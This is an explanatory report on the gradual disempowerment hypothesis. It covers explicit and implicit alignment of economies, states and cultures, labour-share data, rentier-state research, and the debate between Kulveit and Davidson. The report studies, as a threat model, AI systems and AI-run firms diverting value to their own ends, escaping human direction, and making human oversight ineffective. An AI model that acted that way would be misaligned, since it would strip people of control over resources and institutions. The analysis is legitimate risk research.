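# Explicit and implicit alignment of societal systems in the gradual disempowerment argument

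## What the distinction says

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause people to lose their influence over economies, states and cultures step by step, and in the end irreversibly, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. They presented a shorter version, *Position*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July, and by October 2026 the argument had reached general readers through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

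Earlier research on catastrophic AI risk concentrated on people misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons, and on AI systems deceiving their makers and then abruptly taking control. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on either danger. They argue that people could lose their influence even if AI improves without sudden jumps, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

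A societal system is a large arrangement, such as an economy, a state or a culture, in which people act and which shapes their lives in return. AI researchers usually speak of the alignment of a machine, but "Gradual Disempowerment" applies the word to societal systems, where it means the degree to which a system gives people what they want. Systems are aligned if they "broadly incentivize and produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences". This standard is modest, since an economy could feed and house nearly everyone, treat a minority cruelly, and still count as fairly aligned. A footnote adds that the authors do not think present systems satisfy people's preferences entirely, or that these systems are just or ethical.

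### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims:

1. People take part in large societal systems, which in turn shape everyone's future. These systems are "fairly aligned" with human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned: explicit human actions, such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' reliance on human labour and cognition.
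3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and cognition, people become less able to align them in either way.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Misalignment in one system aggravates misalignment in others. A company can turn wealth into influence over regulation, for instance, and the new rules can make it wealthier still.
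6. If several systems drift away from human preferences together, people may end up unable "to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the extreme they could not even keep themselves alive, which is why the authors speak of an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on claims 2 and 3. Without them, the other claims describe a familiar problem in which institutions pursue bad goals and make one another worse, but people eventually bring the institutions under control, partly because institutions need people to run.

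### Explicit and implicit alignment

Explicit alignment comes from deliberate efforts to steer a system, such as votes, boycotts and laws. Implicit alignment arises, even if nobody intends it, because a system cannot work without people's labour, thought or cooperation. For example, an employer who makes cars must keep the workers alive, reasonably healthy and willing to turn up, whatever the employer thinks of them.

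Kulveit and colleagues argue that societal systems' dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They note that even systems that subjected people to confiscation, the loss of basic rights and genocide still needed people to function. This dependence left people with some influence, and it meant that a system that failed to meet basic needs would eventually collapse.

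Implicit alignment is both easy to miss and hard to measure because no country has stopped needing people altogether. A political scientist can compare countries that have elections with countries that don't, but no such comparison is possible here. "Gradual Disempowerment" therefore has no direct evidence of how much effect implicit alignment has, and relies on partial cases, such as states that live on oil revenue.

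If machines take over the labour and the thinking, implicit alignment shrinks almost by definition. The bolder half of the third claim is that explicit alignment shrinks too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, restates the link in a single step: as people become less central to how a system works, their ability to align it declines correspondingly, and they have fewer kinds of action for influencing it. This is plausible for someone who loses a job and with it a say in how a company behaves, but much less obvious for someone who keeps the right to vote.

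### Five test cases

Five acts illustrate the distinction: a citizen votes for a party that promises cheaper housing, a nurse goes on strike, someone buys a loaf of bread, a baker does a day's work, and a soldier refuses an order to fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues do not settle which of these acts are explicit. In their introduction and the ICML abstract, they list consumer choice beside voting as an explicit action, but in the chapter on the economy they treat the preferences that people reveal by buying things as implicit. Each placement is reasonable. "Explicit" describes what a person intends, while "implicit" describes where a person's influence comes from, namely the system's need for people, so an act can easily be both.

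The table below sorts the five acts by each question. The sorting is this report's analysis of the distinction and is not part of the authors' scheme.

| Act | Does the person intend to steer the system? | Does the influence rest on the system needing the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Yes | No, the law gives the vote its effect |
| Strike | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary purchase | No | Yes, while sellers depend on people's spending |
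| Day's work | No | Yes |
| Soldier's refusal | Sometimes | Yes |

Of the vote, the purchase and the soldier's refusal, only the vote works purely by rule. Election officials count a bedridden pensioner's ballot the same way they count a surgeon's. Someone buying bread has no plans for the baking industry, but bakeries still adjust to what sells. A soldier who refuses to carry out a massacre may hope to stop it or may simply want no part in it. In either case, the order fails if enough others also refuse.

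"Need" here must mean a need for people in general, since a hospital can usually replace one striking nurse. Until now the replacement has been another person with much the same wants and scruples, so any influence the first nurse lost stayed among people. When a machine takes over the job, that influence no longer passes to another person.

The argument about AI requires the reading based on need. If a hospital automates nursing completely, the nurses can still intend to steer it as firmly as before, but their strike no longer stops anything. A theory that sorted acts by intention would count the strike among the deliberate controls that survive automation, which is plainly wrong. When acts are sorted by need, the strike loses its force along with the nurses' ordinary work, and a soldier's refusal loses its force once an army can fight without soldiers. This makes part of the third claim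 easy to accept, because much deliberate steering consists of withholding something and fails when nobody needs what is withheld.

This matters for a sociological criticism of the hypothesis. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in the scenario only ever deepen the danger, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They reply that companies with an incentive to replace people would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. The table points to another problem with the objection. Strikes and mutinies work because employers and states need the people taking part, so their past success is weak evidence that they would succeed after automation. The objection is stronger for the period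 before then. Jedlička expects the prospect of AI's effects to set off serious conflict before or during its spread, when people could still withhold work that employers and states need.

On this reading, the claim that influence resting on need disappears when the need does is close to a tautology. The real dispute is therefore about how much of the present alignment rests on need, and whether influence through rules could last without that need.

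### Three strengths of the thesis

Kulveit and colleagues state the first of these points with varying strength. Their executive summary has the strongest version, that alignment has been stable "only because of the necessity of human participation", and the lay summary of *Position* keeps that sentence. In the second of the six claims, the need for human participation is only one of two supports. The chapter on states falls in between, attributing most of the alignment to the state's need for its citizens and the rest to other causes. *Gradual disempowerment*, a restatement by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is the mildest, listing voting, consumer demand and the reliance on human labour and thinking simply as "multiple factors".

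In the strongest version of the claim, societal systems stay aligned only because they need people, and votes and laws just pass on the pressure that this need creates. If that is true, losing the need is enough for the systems to become misaligned, and the conclusion requires little further argument. In a second version, need and explicit control both support alignment. Explicit control might then be enough by itself, so a separate argument is needed to show that it would not be. If need instead creates most of the alignment, the conclusion depends on how well the remaining influences could keep the systems aligned.

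Taken literally, the strongest version also fits the present world badly. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people with severe disabilities, whose labour they do not need. A defender can answer that the state depends on working people, who want this spending. That may be true, but then working people's deliberate choices, and not only the state's need for them, explain the spending.

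The thesis is probably most defensible if "only" applies to "stable", that is, to how long the arrangement lasts. Elections and laws may have the most influence over what the state does in an ordinary year, while the state's need for its citizens deters people in power from abolishing elections and laws. This reading is also the hardest to check, because it is a claim about how rulers would behave in circumstances that no ruler has yet faced.

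### Objections to the starting point

Some critics accept the mechanism but doubt the first claim, that societal systems are fairly aligned today. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues assert this claim without support and then weaken it in the footnote from "fairly aligned" to some degree of alignment, without stating what degree would be enough. The public's compliance with a system also doesn't prove that the system satisfies anyone.

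The essay's evidence comes from the United States. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy issues from 1981 to 2002. They concluded in 2014 that majorities generally lose when they disagree with economic elites or organised interests, and that even fairly large majorities generally do not get the policy changes they favour. The essayist adds that the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, and that news media came to put audience engagement ahead of information after regulators repealed a fairness rule for broadcasters in 1987. If people already struggle to recognise and correct failing institutions, they start the AI transition with less protection than the model assumes.

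In a footnote, 80,000 Hours concedes that societal systems produce wars and harmful pollution. It infers that they still serve human interests on net, because the human population has grown greatly, become richer and come to live longer on average.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Population, wealth and life span are outcomes, and *Gradual Disempowerment* defines alignment mainly by outcomes. Gilens and Page studied whether citizens' opinions affect policy, which is a matter of explicit control. Together, the two findings support the hypothesis more than they weaken it. If American majorities have so little influence on policy and Americans have nevertheless prospered, something other than the vote must account for much of the prosperity. The economy's need for people is one candidate and technical progress is another, and the figures cannot separate them. The same evidence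 weakens the hope that explicit control could take over once the economy no longer needs people. The argument also does not require alignment to be high at the start, since people can lose a mediocre degree of alignment too. The essayist's objection still applies to remedies, many of which assume that institutions can still correct themselves.

Another objection is that Kulveit and colleagues never define the control that they expect people to lose. If control means that the majority gets what it wants, people do not have it now. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a particular company to switch off a data centre, legal protections and procedures would limit what they could do, and even a very large majority could not get it done quickly. Companies already ignore some laws, and a small number of people already hold a great deal of power, mostly for reasons unconnected with AI.

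One can reply that a large majority that cares enough about an issue can usually elect legislators who will change the law, and that when it fails, the obstacle is generally other people with more power. Such failures concern how people divide influence among themselves, whereas the hypothesis concerns the influence they hold as a group. The reply works, but "as a group" is ambiguous. If a few thousand shareholders and officials ended up with all the influence, humanity's total influence would be unchanged, even though almost everyone would have lost nearly all of theirs.

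The sixth claim defines the bottom of the scale as the point where people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way, but the paper has no measure for the levels above it. A workable measure might be how much a system's behaviour would change if people's wants changed. A majority that cannot close a data centre this month would still score well if its wishes altered the law within five years, and changes in what people buy would count on the same scale as changes in how they vote. The measure would be misleading wherever a system shapes what people want, as cultures do. Kulveit and colleagues propose that researchers develop metrics of human and AI influence for the economy, culture and politics.

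## How the economy depends on people

### Wages and spending

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how implicit alignment works in an economy. In a rich country almost anyone can buy a cup, although hardly anyone who helps to supply it cares whether a particular customer gets one. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas do their part mostly for their own gain. Employers pay them because no coffee would reach the shop without them. They spend their wages on housing, food and perhaps coffee. Firms supply these things because people with wages buy them, and the sales fund the next month's wages.

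People support the economy both as workers and as customers, and most can be customers only because somebody needs their work. This makes firms respond to people who have money, not necessarily those in need. *Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that markets also supply things most people find repugnant, and human demand still sustains a large trafficking industry.

### The newest figures

Two statistics roughly measure the loop between wages and consumer spending. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, at about 60%. They describe the labour share as "remarkably stable" for over a century.

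The spending figure is accurate. Americans spent at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). That is roughly 68% of GDP, which was about $33 trillion. But in the bureau's longer series, *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), consumption fell from 74% of GDP in 1929 to 62.7% in 1941 and below 54% in 1942, when the government was buying for a war. An economy can shift away from consumer spending very quickly if another buyer has the money, though in 1942 the government still needed millions of people to work and fight.

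The labour share has fallen since the early 1950s, when it was 65% of output, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest level since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This series covers only nonfarm businesses, about three-quarters of GDP, so it is not directly comparable with the paper's 60%. Labour's share of the whole economy is also low by historical standards. Employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 may become the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

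AI can't explain most of this decline, which began long before companies had access to useful AI. GDN Online attributes it to weaker unions and globalisation, among other forces. Productivity growth is also in line with its long-run average. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, businesses increased output by 2.3% while hours worked rose only 0.2%. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) names early effects of AI as one possible cause of this pattern, alongside efficiency gains and better use of existing staff.

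People's ability to buy things depends less on demand for their labour than the coffee example suggests. The labour share of business output has fallen by twelve percentage points since the early 1950s, yet consumer spending is still close to 70% of GDP. Households evidently spend a good deal of money from sources other than wages, including dividends, pensions, state benefits and borrowing.

### How AI could break the loop

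Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the harder ones to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI may take over that reasoning too. A displaced worker would then be left without a more sophisticated job to move into.

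Competition would push firms to replace people with AI whether or not their managers wanted to. If AI systems come to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply, a company that requires human approval for each decision will lose business to one that doesn't. A human expert also needs years of training, while a firm can run another copy of a trained AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers of people must also pay minimum wages and social contributions and meet safety standards, and few equivalent costs apply to AI.

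The expectation that AI will take over a kind of work can weaken people's position even before AI can do that work well. Students have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to train people to do it. Fewer people then become good at the work, which strengthens the case for automating it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, present a theoretical model of a related problem. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost of checking the result still depends on scarce human time. Where automation is cheap and checking is expensive, a firm can profit by deploying AI without checking its work, while other people bear much of the risk. Automation also reduces the number of people who will later be able to check AI's work, because junior staff gain expertise through the routine tasks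 that firms automate first. Senior staff, meanwhile, turn their experience into training data for the AI systems that will replace them.

In the model, people have a longer-lasting role than in Kulveit and colleagues' account, because verification and responsibility become scarce and well paid. But a shortage of people who can do this verification protects human influence only if firms have to verify.

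In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web", an extreme that automation by competing firms could reach. Highly automated companies sell materials, energy, machines and services to one another, until the group can keep producing without anyone outside it, including human workers and customers. For example, a mining firm sells metal to a robot maker, which sells robots to a builder of data centres, which sells computing power to the mining firm. Every company in the circle has paying customers, so trade can continue, and GDP could grow quickly, even if households buy nothing.

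Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes of such a shift. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because the supply chains they depend on are no longer worth maintaining.

### Why wages might rise first

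A chart in the paper shows a simplified path for wages as AI takes over all tasks within a fixed period. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The chart draws on simulations that Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024.

Wages rise at first because partial automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. Suppose a clinic automates its paperwork and test analysis but still needs a nurse to treat each patient. It can handle more patients, but the nurse's time becomes the bottleneck, so the clinic will pay more for it. As machines take over more tasks, the same workers crowd into fewer jobs. Eventually labour no longer limits production, and an employer will pay a person no more than a machine would cost for the same job. Wages can therefore crash while people still perform some tasks.

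The chart is illustrative and has no calendar dates, and slower or incomplete automation could produce a different curve. Still, it means that rising pay is poor evidence of safety. American real hourly compensation rose 1.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, about half as fast as productivity. That figure is consistent with both the early part of the curve and an ordinary economy with weak unions.

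### Evidence from workplaces

Studies of individual companies show more directly what AI does to jobs. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) covers more than twenty companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, finance and property, and manufacturing. Between 2023 and 2025, the research team interviewed executives introducing generative AI, managers overseeing it and employees using it (MIT Sloan). In the applications the team examined, workers supervised automated systems more and operated processes by hand less (EconoTimes, *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, 2026). The team found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required.

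This is evidence that firms still need people. It is much weaker evidence about whether they will continue to, because the interviews predate the newest models and many of the companies were still experimenting. Employing supervisors also doesn't prove that a firm depends on them. A strike by supervisors would halt the work if the systems cannot run safely without them, but otherwise their jobs may last only until a competitor drops the role. *EconoTimes* also reports that Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn in an August 2026 position paper that users may pay less attention when an AI agent repeatedly asks for approval, and that long automation may erode the skills needed to supervise it. A company could therefore keep a human supervisor for years after that person's oversight had stopped having any effect.

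Disappointing returns may have slowed the change. Peter Krass, writing for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, cites a 2025 MIT report which found that 95% of organisations got no return on generative AI, despite nearly $40 billion of investment. That figure comes from an early stage of a technology that has since improved fast, and it measures profit on AI projects, not demand for workers. Together, the company studies and the national data on hours suggest that AI had changed what people do at work more clearly than it had reduced the economy's need for their work.

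### Who receives the income that wages lose

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2025) objects that the economic argument fails as stated even if the need for human labour disappears. Income that firms do not pay as wages goes to the owners of capital, who are human and could have very capable AI systems invest it for them. Davidson accepts that economic power would become far more concentrated, but argues that people would still hold it.

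Some invented numbers make the objection easier to test. Let output grow from 100 to 1,000 while total wages stay at 60.

| | Before AI | People own and direct all capital | AI-run firms direct half of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wage share | 60% | 6% | 6% |
| Income that people direct | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| People's share of the total | 100% | 100% | 50% |

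In the middle column, the labour share has collapsed and humanity's share has not changed, but income is distributed differently among people. If a tenth of the population owns all the capital and everyone earns the same wage, the other nine-tenths receive 54 both before and after. Their share of all income drops from 54% to 5.4%, so firms have correspondingly less reason to care what these people want.

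People as a whole lose influence only in the last column, where AI-run firms direct 500 of the 1,000 without human involvement. People still have five times their earlier income, so their disempowerment is relative. It would become absolute for many of them if AI-run firms' demand for the same resources raised the prices of land, food and energy more than fivefold.

A falling labour share therefore cannot establish the conclusion alone. The conclusion also depends on income escaping human direction, and Davidson finds little in the paper to explain why it would. AI systems could acquire property and keep what they earn, or they could manage people's money and fail to serve them. Competition does not obviously require AI systems to own property, since an owner can let a system pursue profit unsupervised and still own the proceeds. If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson expects competition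 to push those wages towards the cost of running them, because anyone can quickly add more computing power. The systems would then have little left to save.

### Could people keep what they own?

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) grants that humanity could live as a "rentier class" on the output of an AI economy, but compares today's owners with 18th-century aristocrats, whose land did not stop industrialists from overtaking them. Owning most of the old economy does not guarantee owning the new one. In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit draws on the essay to argue that people would find it hard to hold a representative slice of an economy during radical technological change.

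Davidson answers that people would not have to rely on passive funds, because their AI systems could look for promising companies as venture capitalists do now. Only fairly serious misalignment would make that fail. The historical comparison is also weak because the industrialists were people, so it shows that one group of human owners can displace another. To support the paper's conclusion, AI-run firms would have to play the industrialists' role and also keep their gains from all shareholders.

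Good advice is of limited use to people who aren't allowed to act on it. In the same discussion, someone replying on Kulveit's behalf noted that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant objected that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The reply was that a few AI systems inside the most successful companies could multiply and build on their advantage very quickly. Davidson concluded, it seems correctly, that the restrictions favour people who have both legal access and AI advisers, and disadvantage everyone else as well as AI systems.

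Kulveit also argues that ownership is worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce it. Davidson replies that this is already true, and asks why it should matter more when income comes from capital instead of wages. The person answering for Kulveit gave a good reason. Someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might. Nobody can transfer a person's ability to do useful work to another account, so people can fall back on it when other protections fail. Davidson's objection shows how people could replace the income from work, but not the security of being able to work.

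Legal owners may also lose control of what they own. Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the name of a king who no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter objected that English kings lost such powers through rebellion and bloodshed, which resembles an AI takeover more than a gradual drift. The example still shows that income can belong to someone in name only. An AI-run company might put its shareholders in that position by reinvesting indefinitely in computing power, with no clear distinction between spending that serves them and spending that serves the AI. Davidson called this a distinctive way for an economy to shift towards AI preferences that would work even if AI systems earned no wages.

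Kulveit and Davidson still disagree about how well AI systems would serve the people they act for. Kulveit thinks that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developers want and handles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. Davidson worries much less in that case, and guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with technical alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But Davidson accepts that ordinary competition could push people to hand decisions to AI systems that represent them poorly, even if those systems are not trying to seize power. In Davidson's bleakest scenario, owners still hold their shares, but people can stay in business only by using AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value to the systems' own ends.

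## How states and cultures depend on people

Owners of capital keep their income only while a state enforces their claims, so the economic argument depends on why states serve people. Kulveit and colleagues think states do so mainly because people fund them and carry out their work. Elections give democracies another reason, but even a dictator needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks.

### What governments need from citizens

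Most governments are funded largely by taxes on what their citizens earn and spend. This gives them a reason to pay for schools, roads and courts, which raise the incomes they will later tax. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European states became more responsive partly because of this kind of dependence. Rulers needed money and men for war, and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. If AI companies earned most of a country's income while wages fell, a government could fund itself by taxing those companies and would gain little by making its citizens more productive.

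No government can afford to chase every payment, however. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi argued that most people pay partly by choice, because they expect the government to keep its promises and their neighbours to pay too, though they know that evaders risk punishment. Citizens first gained influence over rulers partly through the bargaining Tilly described. On Levi's account, they keep some of it from day to day because a government that loses their trust must spend more to collect the same money. With AI, a government might need fewer people's payments, and automated surveillance could make it cheaper to enforce the rest.

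Rulers also need people willing to use force for them. A government that badly harms the groups from which it recruits soldiers and police risks a coup, or may find that nobody defends it against one. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Replacing them with autonomous weapons would remove this check, and a small number of loyal operators might be able to direct many weapons. The public's last resort is revolt, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and break it up before it put any pressure on the government.

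Officials and judges have a less visible influence, because they decide how general rules apply to particular people. A benefits officer may accept a late form from a widow, and a judge may read a harsh law narrowly. They can also take bribes or act on their prejudices, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that an AI-run administration might be less corrupt and more efficient. But if AI systems draft, interpret and apply the law, fewer people can refuse to carry out a cruel policy. The law could also become so complicated that citizens need an AI system to understand it.

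These dependences could end at different times. A government could stop needing its citizens' taxes as soon as AI companies earn enough, but it would still need human soldiers until machines could police a city. Some oil-rich states have been in roughly this position for decades. They have plenty of money of their own but still need people to guard and administer the state.

### Competition between states

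Competitive pressure might force a government to replace people in its army and offices even if it would prefer to keep them. In *Anarchy as Architect* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), Morgan MacInnes and co-authors argue that such pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing, and that under it "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Even a technology that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it makes unequal forms of rule more competitive.

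Sovereign territorial states displaced rival forms of organisation. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argued that they had competitive advantages, partly because their more rational economic organisation went with a greater capacity to wage war. In the age of mass armies and factories, competition between states often benefited ordinary people, because a state with a large, educated and willing population was usually stronger than one without. If machines fight, work and administer better than people, states that rely least on people gain the advantage.

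This matters more when competition is harsher. Conquest rarely eliminates states today, and a rich country with peaceful neighbours can remain quite inefficient, though one that fears invasion has less choice.

### Evidence from oil states

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that gets most of its income from sources such as oil and little from taxing its citizens. In the standard definition, the money comes from abroad, goes directly to the government, and takes only a few people to produce. Oil has at times provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman and several of their neighbours.

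In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted how democratic a country was five years later. The study covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and used a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. It controlled for income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population, events that affected all countries in a given year, and membership of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Greater reliance on oil exports predicted a lower score. For a country as reliant on them as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola was in the mid-1990s, the estimated loss from oil alone was 1.5 points.

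Exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect. Ross points out that farming employs far more people for the same value of exports and that most of the money goes to private sellers. This fits the idea that governments respond to people whose work they need, although it doesn't show whether the work or the flow of money matters more.

The evidence for the tax mechanism itself is weaker. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but adding taxes to the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. The effect of taxes also faded when Ross measured them two or three years earlier instead of one. Military spending explained about 6% of the oil effect. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand that governments account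 for their spending. Heavy taxes there had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that no model captures. Researchers can address this by comparing each country only with itself over time. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied the approach to much more data, covering 1800 to 2006, and found no tendency for oil to reduce democracy. They also examined, one at a time, 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Eight seemed to fit the theory, 19 became more democratic as their resource income rose, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

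*The big oil change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that the long period it covered had hidden a recent change. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies took most of the oil profits in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, expropriation raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

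Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as producers with oil income above $500 per person. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross compared countries with themselves over time. They also criticised the case-by-case evidence for lacking a control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. Lall later used a statistical method for filling in missing data and reached the same conclusion.

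The timing supports the paper's use of rentier states. Many of these countries already had oil before the 1970s, but their governments did not yet control most of the income. But oil prices also rose sharply in that decade, and Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change.

The estimated effect is also fairly small. With 1980 as the starting point, an increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years. With 1984 as the starting point, the drop was 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find that oil income keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no effect, on average, on existing democracies. Ross (2015), reviewing the research since 2001, likewise found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Swenson and Schmoll studied Guyana,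 where enormous oil reserves were recently discovered, in *Ballots over Barrels* and found that oil had not fundamentally transformed politics in the way the theory predicts.

The research on oil is therefore better evidence that dictatorships with their own income will last than that democracies with their own income will decay. AI could have larger effects than this research suggests, because oil has never replaced a government's soldiers or officials, and no country provides a test of what happens when something does.

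### Welfare without influence

Norway has a lot of oil and one of the highest standards of living in the world. By 2025 its state investment fund held over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident. Norwegians elect the governments that manage the fund. The country already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and critical news media when it found oil. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, doubts that countries in a very different position could easily copy it.

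Oman's citizens gained a great deal despite having little political power. Under Sultan Qaboos, public services expanded quickly, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea was also an autocracy with similar resource income per person, but its child death rate fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's small circle controlled the oil money.

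If alignment means that people get what they want, Oman's government was much better aligned than Equatorial Guinea's, at least on child survival. If it also requires that people can change what the government does, neither was well aligned. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies can live comfortably for decades with little influence over their government, and they have few ways to object if the ruler's priorities change.

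The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain the contrast by the threat of revolt. They expect oil-rich autocrats to keep the money for a small circle unless a credible threat makes it safer to share, and they argue that most Gulf monarchies built welfare states under such threats. If they are right, Gulf welfare does not prove that people do well when a state does not need them. These rulers had little need for taxes, but they still needed the public not to rebel. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that need too.

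### The intelligence curse

In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the same reasoning to AI and called the problem "the intelligence curse". They think AI able to replace most labour would be like oil, because it needs huge investment, a few organisations would control it, and it would bring in money without much help from the public. Economists usually model AI instead as a tool that makes workers more productive, like the steam engine. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring them revenue or can threaten their hold on power, and that AI would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

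Teaching is one example in the gradual disempowerment argument. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a government that no longer expects to tax educated workers has less reason to fund schools. The same applies to other jobs that people would like humans to do, if customers have no income and the state has no motive to pay.

Drago and Laine expect governments to rely increasingly on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and they suggest that a shift towards such proportions would be a sign of the curse. But Norway is their best example of a country that escaped it, so the source of a government's revenue is a poor warning sign without information about its institutions. In Ross's results, the tax measure that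 went with more democracy combined personal and corporate taxes, so we cannot tell from it whether a government that taxes a few very profitable companies would behave like one that taxes its voters or like one that sells oil.

Countries have avoided the resource curse through strong institutions or by developing industries that depend on people's work. Drago and Laine cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with fairly strong democracies did not. Saudi Arabia is trying to diversify its economy, partly because demand for oil may not last. Drago and Laine doubt that diversification would help much against AI, because the new industries could also use AI and, unlike oil, AI will not run out.

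They also consider the Gulf states' approach, in which rulers share wealth because they fear revolt. They reject it because rulers can return to repression later, and because surveillance and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. The remaining option is democratic institutions, ideally strong ones in place before AI supplies most of the state's revenue.

### Schools and obedience

The dependence argument can make a state's need for people seem more benign than it has been. Kulveit and colleagues describe universal public education as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, and cite Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) in support. Paglayan does connect mass schooling with what states needed, but argues that governments expanded primary schooling after civil wars largely to teach obedience and prevent further rebellion.

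A ruler who needs people can try to satisfy them or to make them easier to govern, and a school can serve both purposes. The citation supports the claim that dependence leads states to invest in people, but not that the investment gives people what they want. It also complicates the forecast, because a government that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to educate them and, if it also no longer feared them, less reason to indoctrinate them.

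Schooling can still help people in ways that rulers did not intend. Kulveit and colleagues note that the need to invest in education helped South Korea and Taiwan move from autocracy to democracy about two generations later. People who learn to read in schools meant to make them obedient can also read opposition pamphlets. Implicit alignment has often worked indirectly like this, because rulers could not get capable workers and soldiers without also making people better able to resist them.

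### Ideas and the people who carry them

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. Following the researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, they treat culture as evolving. Ideas and habits vary, people copy some more than others, and the most copied become common. A recipe or a way of settling disputes may spread because the people who adopt it do well. Other ideas spread because they exploit people's weaknesses or because someone imposes them.

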